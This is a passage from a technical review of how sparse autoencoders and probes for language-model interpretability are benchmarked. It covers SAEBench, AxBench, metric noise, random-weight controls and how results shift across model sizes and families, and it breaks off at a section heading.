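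The ranking in step 4 uses raw strength, which disadvantages features of small magnitude. Suppose one latent averages 5 on French texts and 4 on all others, while another is always 0.3 on French texts and zero elsewhere. The second latent is a perfect detector of French, but the ranking selects the first at $k = 1$ because its difference is larger (1 versus 0.3).

The test also doesn't measure whether the SAE has learned the right directions, because it never uses the decoder. Chanin took a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent had another latent's direction. Accuracy at $k = 5$ went from 85.8% to 85.7%. An SAE with random weights, and a threshold set so that about as many latents fired as in the original, still scored 74.4%. A score of 75% is therefore almost no evidence that an SAE has learned anything in training, even though guessing would give about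 50%.

### SAEBench

In 2025, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues released SAEBench, which became the standard test suite for SAEs. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, the six in the table plus p-annealing, a ReLU variant that changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and were trained on one middle layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The researchers also varied sparsity from about 20 to 1,000 active latents per token (called L0), because many scores depend on it.

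SAEBench has eight metrics. Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. For automated interpretability, a language model describes a latent from example passages, then uses the description to predict which other passages activate the latent. k-sparse probing and an absorption score test how well individual latents match concepts. RAVEL tests whether changing some latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while still associating Paris with French. The unlearning test suppresses latents tied to biology and checks whether the model gets worse at hazardous biology questions but not at other subjects.

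The remaining two metrics test whether a small group of latents contains a whole concept and nothing else. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe for profession trained on biased data, such as data in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The evaluator sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much this closes the accuracy gap with an unbiased probe. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate probe for each of several professions. The evaluator zeroes the latents that matter most to one probe, then subtracts the other probes' average loss of accuracy from that probe's loss.

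Developers of new SAEs had mostly judged them by how well they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity. With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. But Matryoshka, fifth on this list, did best on five of the eight metrics at typical sparsities. The p-annealing SAEs beat the Gated ones on absorption despite worse reconstruction. ReLU, last on the list, scored best on probing with a single latent when the SAEs had 65,000 latents and more than 200 of them were active. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that better reconstruction doesn't reliably lead to better performance on the tasks people want SAEs for.

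A larger dictionary didn't help consistently either. Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and made individual latents easier to describe, but absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Someone looking for a general concept could therefore do worse with the larger dictionary. The researchers gave every SAE the same amount of training data, so the larger dictionaries had less data per latent.

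### SAEs against probes trained on labels

SAEBench ranks SAEs against each other. Its developers acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks, but they kept those tasks for variety. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) focused on comparing SAEs with simpler methods. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical, and compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with classifiers trained directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B.

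They expected SAEs to help most under difficult conditions, because a classifier that starts from meaningful units should need fewer examples. They tested four such conditions:

- scarce data, with between 2 and 1,024 training examples
- class imbalance, with between 5% and 95% of examples positive
- label noise, with up to half the training labels flipped
- a shift between training and test data, such as English prompts in training and French ones in the test

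For the first two conditions, they imitated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. One version of this practitioner chose from five standard classifiers, including logistic regression and a small neural network. The other could also choose SAE probes with 16 or 128 latents. If SAEs add anything, the second practitioner should score better on the test data. Selecting on validation data avoids the mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happened to do best on the test set.

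Having SAE probes available made no meaningful difference at any level of data scarcity or class imbalance. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The validation set would be misleading under label noise or shifted data, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those settings, and the SAE probe did worse.

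One of the SAE's latents detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it didn't activate on the French phrase at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was therefore too broad.

The choice of baseline mattered as much as the choice of SAE. In 2024, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. They took each latent's highest value across all the tokens in a prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues adopted the multi-token approach, the share of tasks that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to. Even on one fixed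 model, a comparison is unfair if one method uses more of the text than the other.

Scarce and noisy labels make a concept harder to learn, and class imbalance makes it rarer, but none of these conditions weakens the feature in the activations. A probe's advantage under them therefore doesn't show that it would also do better on features that are small in magnitude or masked by other features.

### AxBench

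*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses many more concepts, with 500 for each of two layers in two Gemma models. Each concept is a language model's description of an SAE latent. GPT-4o-mini wrote passages that expressed each concept. The evaluation set also included passages that used a related word in a different sense, to catch methods that only match words. Each supervised method had 144 labelled examples per concept.

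The simplest method, difference in means, averages the activations for passages with the concept, subtracts the average for passages without it, and uses the result as the direction to look for. ReFT-r1, a new method that Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detecting a concept and steering the model towards it. The scores are average AUROCs:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 |
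|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 |
| Language model reading the text | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 |
| Word counts | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 |

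The SAEs' low score in the bottom row is mostly due to the descriptions. When the researchers used the labelled examples to pick the best latent from the same SAE, the average rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing nine-tenths of the gap to difference in means. Wu and colleagues accept that the SAEs' poor results partly reflect the quality of automatic descriptions, which tend to be about particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

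The word-count classifier's score is a problem for the whole benchmark. The classifier uses no activations, yet it averages 0.914, only about 0.03 below the best method. Most of what the other methods detect can therefore be detected from the words alone, partly because text written by a language model has regularities that a classifier can exploit. AxBench is good evidence that an SAE latent's description can't be trusted, but much weaker evidence about which method best reads a model's internal representations.

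Wu and colleagues also tested the methods when the concept was rare, by adding 3,600 negative passages so that only about 1% of passages contained it. The ranking hardly changed, and the SAEs still did poorly.

SAEs also did badly in the second half of AxBench, which tests steering, or changing what a model writes. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at this task. It applies AxBench's ratings to Gemma-2-9B-IT, with concepts from Stack Exchange forums. Because it studies steering, it doesn't overturn AxBench's detection results.

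### The case for SAEs as discovery tools

The main advantage of SAEs over supervised methods is that nobody has to name the concept first. Neither comparison tests this, because both start from a list of concepts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and say the two approaches could complement each other.

The best evidence that SAEs help with discovery comes from critics of SAEs, Kantamneni and colleagues. While looking through SAE latents, they found one that seemed to activate on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known grammar dataset labelled as correct. They asked three language models to vote on 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, and the majority disagreed with the label for 25% of them. On the sentences with wrong labels, this latent was more accurate than logistic regression trained on the dataset's labels. Across all the sentences, the two were about equally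 accurate.

The researchers then went back to the logistic regression and found that its most confident "errors" exposed the same bad labels. This made them doubt that SAEs were necessary. Their doubt is fair, but they went back to look because of what the SAE had shown them. They also concede that a trained classifier gives only one broad direction, while an SAE can split a concept into several parts that a researcher can examine separately. A fair test of discovery would hide a concept from the researchers and record which method led them to it and how much searching that took.

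### How large a difference has to be

All of these comparisons rely on the assumption that a higher score means a better method. Chanin, who also contributed to SAEBench, tested that assumption for six of its evaluations. One of the six, sae-probes, is a newer version of k-sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues instead of the original five.

The first test was simply to run each evaluation five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Since the SAE doesn't change, any spread in the scores is noise. If the standard deviation of one score is $s$, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so Chanin multiplies by 2.78 where a well-measured $s$ would need 1.96. Two SAEs with one run each must then differ by about $3.93s$ before the difference is significant at the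 95% level:

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k = 1$ | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, $k = 5$ | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Original sparse probing, $k = 1$ | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Original sparse probing, $k = 5$ | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
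| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents removed, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. These thresholds come from one SAE, and the noise varied by up to a factor of about two across the four SAEs Chanin tested. They also don't account for random variation between SAE training runs, so they are too low for claims about SAE designs.

In the audit, Chanin measured two public SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, one with about 16,000 latents and one with about 65,000. On sae-probes at $k = 5$ they scored 0.806 and 0.800, a gap within the noise. On SCR with 10 latents removed they scored 0.287 and 0.174, a gap more than three times the smallest reliable difference. The smaller SAE would almost certainly score higher on SCR again in another run, but this repeatability doesn't show that it is the better SAE.

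Chanin tested whether the scores track quality by training 35 SAEs on synthetic activations from SynthSAEBench, whose true features are known. He then measured how well each metric's ranking of the SAEs matched their ranking by true quality, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. When quality meant learning the right directions, sparse probing with 16 latents scored between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the type of concept. TPP with 10 latents removed scored −0.03. SCR scored 0.65 with 10 latents removed but −0.64 with 500 removed, where it tended to rank worse SAEs higher. Even with 10 removed, SCR ranked an SAE with perfect features below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

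Sparse probing has a weakness here too, because it separates bad SAEs from decent ones better than it separates decent ones from good ones. For single features that the SAEs should have learned, nearly every SAE scored above 99% with 16 latents, although the quality of their directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so Chanin couldn't check them this way.

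The last part of the audit followed real SAEs through training. A useful metric should generally rise as an SAE learns, but SCR and TPP with 500 latents removed fell in all four SAEs in a mixed set of BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs. SCR with 10 latents removed, a standard setting, fell in both BatchTopK SAEs.

Chanin then tried a harder case, which is also more realistic for anyone improving a method step by step. He trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in only one setting, the number of nested dictionaries sampled at each training step, and trained each from three random seeds. For each metric, he calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the setting, the seed and the point in training. The setting accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven of 34 metrics, a level that noise alone would reach less than once in a thousand trials. Four of the seven were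 basic measures such as reconstruction error. The others were sae-probes at $k = 1$ and $k = 5$ and one of the RAVEL scores.

The metrics that best distinguish similar SAEs are mostly the reconstruction measures that SAEBench found to be poor predictors of performance on other tasks. On nine of the 34 metrics, the winner was different for each seed. With four candidates and three seeds, this could easily happen by chance, but a winner published from a single seed could also be due to chance.

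Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP, which weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs because these were two of the five metrics on which they led. Their advantage is probably still real, though its size is uncertain. SAEBench mainly reported results with 20 latents removed, and at that setting SCR still agreed with true quality in the synthetic test. Matryoshka SAEs also led on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, and they detected known features best in SynthSAEBench.

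For future benchmarks, Chanin suggests using more datasets per metric, training the probes inside each test more carefully, and choosing latents by a repeatable method instead of sampling them randomly. Of the practical metrics, sae-probes was the most reliable, possibly because it already does the first two. Even with all three changes, a benchmark would not test faint features unless its designers also selected concepts by how strongly they appear in the activations.

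### When the model changes

A ranking from one model may not hold on another. Matryoshka SAEs had a clear advantage on SCR in Gemma-2-2B but none in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work, and they used Gemma for their main conclusions. Their explanation is plausible, but the two models also come from different families, and SCR is one of the metrics that failed Chanin's audit.

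AxBench shows how easily a change of model can be misread. The average score for SAE latents chosen by description falls from 0.745 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to 0.645 on the 9-billion-parameter one. Latents chosen with labelled examples score 0.918 and 0.916, so the larger model's SAEs still had good detectors that the descriptions failed to identify. The drop is therefore not evidence that SAEs detect features less well in larger models. The two models were also tested on different concepts. The ranking of methods can change between layers of the same model too. ReFT-r1 came first in three of the four combinations of model and layer but scored below word counts at layer 31 of the larger model.

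Kantamneni and colleagues' result has held up better. They repeated their tests with ordinary, scarce, imbalanced and mislabeled data on Llama-3.1-8B, using TopK SAEs from a different team, and again found that SAE probes had no advantage. This supports the ranking across two model families, but Llama-3.1-8B is about the same size as Gemma-2-9B, so it doesn't show whether the ranking holds at other sizes.

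## Applying one method to models of different sizes and families

Another way to work out how much of a result is due to the method and how much to the model is to keep the method fixed and change the model. This is difficult because a larger model differs from a smaller one in several ways at once, and some of the method's settings mean something different on each model.

### What else changes with size

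Parameter count is only loosely related to the quantities that matter to a feature detector, as the published configurations of seven common subject models show:

| Subject model | Layers | Width of the residual stream | 16,384 latents as a multiple of the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 512 | 32 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 4 |
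| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 2,304 | 7.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 36 | 2,048 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 3,584 | 4.6 |

Qwen-2.5-3B has more parameters than Gemma-2-2B but a narrower residual stream, so, other things being equal, the interference formula predicts slightly worse detection of faint features in Qwen. A larger model can also have fewer layers. Layer 10 is well past the middle of Pythia-1B but before the middle of the smaller Pythia-410M.

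Models of different sizes can also differ in their training data. EleutherAI, a research group, built the Pythia models for such comparisons and trained every size on the same text in the same order. Google trained Gemma-2-2B on about 2 trillion tokens and Gemma-2-9B on about 8 trillion, so a difference between their results may come from the extra text.

The scale of the activations also affects any method with a fixed penalty or threshold. In the earlier example of a ReLU SAE with $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature of strength 0.2 gives a reading of zero. If another model has the same features at twice the strength, this feature has strength 0.4 and gives a reading of 0.2, so the SAE detects it even though it is no stronger relative to the other features. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by rescaling each model's activations to the same average squared length before training.

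No such correction exists for the number of features, which nobody knows, so a researcher must decide how many latents each model's SAE should have. Giving every SAE 16,384 latents leaves wider models with fewer latents per dimension. Setting the number of latents to a fixed multiple of the model's width gives larger models larger dictionaries, and dictionary size alone changes the scores.

### Two early studies of scale

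*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), an early study, examined more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included programming languages, parts of speech and people's occupations. For each feature, the researchers trained linear classifiers on only $k$ neurons from a layer, varying $k$ to see how few neurons were enough to detect it.

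On average, larger models concentrated a feature in fewer neurons, but individual features varied widely. Some had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models. Others split into finer features as the model grew, and many stayed the same or changed with no clear pattern. A study of only a few features could therefore find almost any trend with size.

The average trend could also arise because larger models have more neurons to search. A layer of Pythia-6.9B has 16,384 neurons, eight times as many as a layer of Pythia-70M, so its best single neuron is likely to fit a feature better even if the larger model doesn't organise its features any differently. Scoring on held-out text, as Gurnee and colleagues did, guards against chance matches in the training sample but doesn't remove this advantage. Running the same search on untrained models of each size would measure the advantage.

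Researchers have since moved mostly from neurons to SAE latents, and SAEBench adapted its k-sparse probing test from this work. Widening the dictionary also splits SAE latents into finer ones, even when the subject model stays the same, so finding more specific units in a larger model doesn't show that the model itself has more specific features.

The other early study came from OpenAI. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and on a series of models of increasing size up to GPT-4, where their largest dictionary had 16 million latents. They found that the reconstruction error of a fully trained SAE with $n$ latents, $k$ of them active, closely followed

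$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}.$$

The Greek letters are constants fitted to one subject model. If $k$ is fixed, the first term is proportional to $n^{\beta_n + \gamma \ln k}$. The exponent is negative, so this term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and it shrinks faster when more latents are active. The second term doesn't depend on $n$, so it is the error that remains however many latents the SAE has, and only a larger $k$ reduces it.

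When Gao and colleagues kept $k$ constant and changed the subject model, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error and benefited less from each increase in dictionary size. An SAE that works well on a small model will therefore reconstruct a large model's activations poorly unless its dictionary grows by more than one might expect.

This could mean that larger models have more features in total, or that they have more features active at each token, which a constant $k$ doesn't allow for. The difference matters for faint features, because a wider model loses some or all of its advantage if more features are active at once. The reconstruction law alone isn't enough to distinguish the two possibilities.

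Later work has mostly weakened the link between this law and feature detection. SAEBench showed that lower reconstruction error doesn't reliably improve performance on other tasks. Gao and colleagues had also tried a probing measure across 61 classification datasets and found it noisy. The law is still useful for deciding how large an SAE to train, but it doesn't predict which concepts the SAE will detect.

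### Dictionary width is a size of its own

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how reliably a latent activates on texts similar to those already known to activate it. For each latent, they collected 15 passages that activated it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. The procedure doesn't use a written description of the latent, so a bad description, the main problem for SAEs in AxBench, can't lower the score.

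Many latents with good descriptions had gaps in their activation. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about a million latents, 1,347 of the tested latents scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretability. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 activated on a fifth or fewer.

Most of the misses seem to come from the latents rather than from flaws in the passages GPT-4.1-mini wrote. Tian and colleagues mixed passages that had failed to activate a latent with real passages that had activated it. Annotators, who didn't know which was which, compared each passage with examples of what the latent responds to. They rated 79% of the failed passages "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the real ones.

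Across 29 public Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, average sensitivity fell as dictionaries widened, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The share of suitable passages that a latent missed roughly doubled, from about 7% to about 14%. The decline remained after the researchers controlled for how often latents activate. It also appeared in all seven SAE designs from SAEBench, even Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested dictionaries are meant to prevent this kind of gap.

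Some of the decline could be because latents in wider dictionaries have narrower meanings, which are harder to imitate from 15 examples. The human ratings make this unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the annotators saw only 62 failed passages.

The result matters for weak features because researchers widen dictionaries partly to capture concepts that a smaller dictionary has too few latents to represent. A wider dictionary may contain a latent for such a concept, but that latent may miss more of the concept's occurrences. For example, if an auditor relies on a latent for harmful requests that fails to activate on one in seven clear cases, its failure to activate is poor evidence that a weak instance of the concept is absent.

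That last step is an inference, because Tian and colleagues didn't measure how strongly each passage expressed its concept. They also excluded rare latents, which had fewer than 15 activating passages in a sample of 2 million tokens, and latents that stopped activating with less surrounding text. Together these filters removed 51% of latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of 1 million. The averages therefore leave out most of the latents most likely to represent rare features.

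The effects of SAE width and model size are also easy to confuse. A researcher who follows OpenAI's law will train a wider SAE for a larger model, and its latents may be less sensitive because the SAE is wider rather than because the model is larger. Testing several widths on each model separates the two effects. Karvonen and colleagues did this with Gemma Scope SAEs of 16,000 to a million latents, on three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In both models, wider SAEs had better reconstruction but more absorption, the same trade-off that SAEBench had found in its own SAEs. Their SCR and TPP scores were also lower.

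Scores also depended on the layer. Sparse probing scores rose in later layers of both Gemma models, while unlearning scores were close to zero at the latest layer tested, whatever the width. If a comparison uses a single layer from each model, a difference between layers could look like a difference between models.

### Scores from models that have learned nothing

If a method measures what a model has learned, it should score much worse on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on several versions of each model:

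- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but with the trained vectors for each token kept
- a control that used the trained model but fed it a new random vector for every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice

The main measure was fuzzing, a version of automated interpretability. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct described each latent, then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged from the description whether those tokens had activated the latent. The researchers tested 100 latents from each SAE and scored the answers by AUROC.

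On Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores for the trained model and the randomised versions overlapped across the layers. Only the control fell to around 0.5, which is chance level. A good fuzzing score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

The untrained models do well because text already has the structure that SAEs look for. Each word is absent from most positions, and in these models each token starts out with its own fixed vector. If an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

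$$W\sum_i c_i d_i = \sum_i c_i\,(W d_i).$$

The directions have changed, but the strengths are the same and just as sparse, even if $W$ is random. A real transformer isn't linear, so this is only part of the explanation. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a random two-layer network can preserve sparse structure and perhaps strengthen it, but they leave open which effect dominates in transformers.

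The latents of untrained models are mostly simple. One activated on the word "trainers", whether it meant shoes or people, and another on "papers". The researchers measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread increased in later layers, while in the randomised ones it stayed low. Some latents in the trained model responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. The average fuzzing score does not show this difference, because single-word latents are very easy to describe.

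AUROC rose with model size for every version, trained or untrained, except the control. The gap between trained and randomised models was wider in Pythia-70M than in the larger models. A rise in AUROC with model size therefore does not by itself show that SAEs work better on larger models, because models that have learned nothing show a similar rise.

Larger dictionaries may explain the rise. Heap and colleagues gave each SAE 64 latents for every dimension of the residual stream, or about 33,000 for Pythia-70M and 262,000 for Pythia-6.9B. They suggest that latents in larger dictionaries are more specific and so easier to recognise from a description. However, a tiny SAE for Pythia-1B, with two latents per dimension and only four active at a time, scored about as well on fuzzing as the full-sized one, though it did much worse at reconstruction. Dictionary size may therefore not fully explain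 the rise.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar check for SAEBench and got a less alarming result. They trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, one set on the fully trained model and the other on the model before training. The SAEs from the trained model scored much higher on sparse probing and SCR, but only slightly higher on automated interpretability. In a web summary, Karvonen and colleagues wrote that SAEs on trained models generally scored significantly higher on every metric except TPP, which slightly overstates the difference in automated interpretability.

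SAEBench suggests that the two studies differ partly because they score descriptions differently. It scores a description by how well it can be used to predict which passages activate a latent, a task called detection, rather than which tokens do. But Heap and colleagues also tried detection, on Pythia-1B among others, and again found similar scores. The difference between a slight lead and no clear lead is small, and neither result supports using automated interpretability to show that an SAE has found learned features. Sparse probing passes the test much more convincingly, at least on this one layer of one model.

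A probe on the full activations reached 94% accuracy in the trained Pythia-1B and 84% in the untrained one. Most of the information the probe needs is therefore available from the words themselves, even after random weights have processed them. A method's score on a trained model means little without its score on an untrained model of the same size.

Subtracting the two scores doesn't always work. SAEs on the untrained model got higher TPP scores than those on the trained model, which doesn't mean that they separate concepts better. TPP is based on drops in probe accuracy, and the probes on the two models start from different accuracies. Karvonen and colleagues warn that they designed SAEBench's metrics to compare SAEs on the same model, and that comparing scores between models can mislead. This warning applies equally to comparisons between small and large trained models.

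### Ninety SAEs on three models

*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a crossed design. The researchers trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B), five SAE designs and six sparsity levels. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents and was trained on activations from a layer near the middle of the model. They tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are also better for steering.

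They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated score and steering with the AxBench procedure. To steer, they added a latent's direction to the activations while the model answered an instruction. A language model then gave the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one makes the score zero.

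The study compares the two rankings using Kendall's $\tau$. With no ties, $\tau$ is the share of SAE pairs in which the more interpretable SAE also steers better, minus the share in which it doesn't. Over all 90 SAEs, $\tau$ was 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs.

| Kendall's $\tau$ (95% interval) | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sampled latents | 0.22 (−0.06 to 0.48) | 0.46 (0.21 to 0.66) | 0.31 (0.05 to 0.53) |
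| Latents selected for steering | −0.05 (−0.31 to 0.21) | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.44) | 0.03 (−0.26 to 0.32) |

The link is positive in all three models, but in the smallest it could be zero. The intervals overlap so much that the differences between models could easily be due to chance. The link is strongest in the middle-sized model, which comes from a different family, so there is no sign of a steady trend with size.

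The second row uses only latents that strongly change the model's confidence in its next word when amplified. These latents steer much better, but among them the link between interpretability and steering performance is indistinguishable from zero in every model. An SAE's interpretability score is therefore at best a weak predictor of how well its latents steer.

Wang and colleagues also report the steering score of each design on each model, which shows whether a ranking of methods survives a change of model. The table gives the score for all sampled latents, followed by the score for selected latents:

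| SAE design | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.133 → 0.516 | 0.194 → 0.464 | 0.161 → 0.353 |
| Gated | 0.117 → 0.303 | 0.132 → 0.395 | 0.122 → 0.143 |
| JumpReLU | 0.131 → 0.238 | 0.155 → 0.448 | 0.113 → 0.258 |
| ReLU | 0.142 → 0.280 | 0.183 → 0.364 | 0.140 → 0.393 |
| TopK | 0.142 → 0.301 | 0.192 → 0.325 | 0.174 → 0.300 |
| Average | 0.133 → 0.328 | 0.171 → 0.399 | 0.142 → 0.289 |

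Before selection, Gated and JumpReLU are the bottom two on every model, sometimes by tiny margins. After selection, the order depends on the model. Gated is second on the smaller Gemma and last on the larger one, while ReLU is fourth on the smaller and first on the larger. Someone who tested only one of these two models could reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

The size of the model affects the scores less than the choice of latents does. Before selection, the average scores on the three models lie within 0.04 of each other, and selection adds 0.15 to 0.23. The larger Gemma scores slightly higher than the smaller one before selection, but lower after it. Part of the gain is probably artificial, because the researchers tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best.

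None of these scores measures detection. Steering uses a latent's decoder direction, while detection depends on the encoder and its threshold. A latent with the right direction and too high a threshold would steer well but miss the concept when the model represented it weakly. The study varied both the method and the model, but not how strongly the models represented the concepts.

Using 16,000 latents for every model keeps the dictionary size constant but makes its width relative to the model's activations vary. The dictionary is about eight times as wide as Qwen's activations but less than five times as wide as Gemma-2-9B's. Gemma-2-9B may therefore have needed a larger dictionary to achieve its best results.

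### What carries over between families

Some patterns hold in more than one family. SAEBench used the same training procedure on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and found consistent reconstruction trends. Tian and colleagues found that latents become less sensitive in both models as the dictionary widens. They also found that ReLU SAEs had the lowest sensitivity on Gemma and were among the lowest on Pythia. The agreement is more convincing because the two models differ in size as well as family.

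The metrics that depend on labelled concepts were much less consistent. SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption all showed substantially different patterns on Pythia and Gemma. If the smaller model represents the concepts more weakly, as Karvonen and colleagues suggest, these tests partly measure the subject model even when they are meant to rank SAEs.

SCR scores can differ between models even when the improvement is the same, because the score is the share of the accuracy gap between a biased probe and an unbiased one that is closed by removing latents. Suppose removing the latents adds 2 percentage points of accuracy in each of two models. If the gap is 20 points in the first model and 5 in the second, the scores are 0.10 and 0.40. The second SAE looks four times as good for the same improvement, and any noise in the measurement grows by the same factor.

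The absorption score has a different problem, which is that it tests each model on a different set of words. It counts only words whose first letter a probe can identify correctly from the model's activations. This rule makes sense for comparing SAEs on one model, since an SAE shouldn't be expected to find information that a probe can't. But when two models are compared, the weaker one might be tested only on its easiest cases, while the stronger one is also tested on words that were excluded for the weaker one. A fair comparison would use the words that pass the check in both models and report separately how many fail in each.

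The unlearning test also depends on what a model can do. Unlearning can only remove knowledge that a model has, and Gemma-2-2B scored well enough on only one of the available test sets.

Comparisons between families are most useful for testing whether a ranking of methods holds, as Kantamneni and colleagues did when they repeated their probing tests on Llama-3.1-8B. A difference in raw score between, say, Qwen and Gemma is much harder to interpret because the models differ in tokenizer, training text and architecture, and no two public models from different families differ in only one of these.

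### Models built to be interpretable

All these methods examine a model after training. Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, instead builds the concepts into training. Its paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's models become easier to interpret as they get larger.

The method needs a very large set of labels. To produce them, the researchers collected free-form tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts and trained a labelling model to mark where each concept appears in over a trillion tokens. The language model is then trained to predict these concepts. A concept module sits between its last layer and its output, so that each output score is an exact sum of contributions from known concepts and a remainder for everything else.

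Madsen and colleagues trained models across a thousandfold range of computing power. Some predicted one token after another in the usual way, and others were diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens. They trained both kinds with and without the concept module. Adding the module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. With more computing power, the models that had the module predicted concepts more accurately, separated known concepts from the remainder more cleanly, and passed more of each prediction through the concepts. Their largest model, Steerling-8B, came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

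This test of scale is well controlled in one respect, because every model uses the same training recipe. But these models learn to predict concepts as well as text, so it is not very surprising that they get better at both with more training. The models' developer produced the results, which don't show that ordinary models also become easier to interpret as they grow.

They also provide little evidence about weak features. Known concepts have labels and dedicated places in the model, unlike faint concepts that nobody thought to name. Anything outside the 33,000 concepts ends up in the remainder, where researchers would still need an SAE or a probe to find it. Researchers could use the versions trained without the concept module to test whether the training helps with these concepts too. They could run the same SAE method on matched models with and without the module, at several sizes, and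 look for concepts that were not on the list.

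## Language models that read activations, and what their size contributes

Researchers usually build an activation reader from the subject model, so larger subject models tend to have larger readers. A larger pair can therefore score higher because of either model, and separating their effects requires experiments that vary only the reader, only the subject model or only the training.

### Vocabulary lenses

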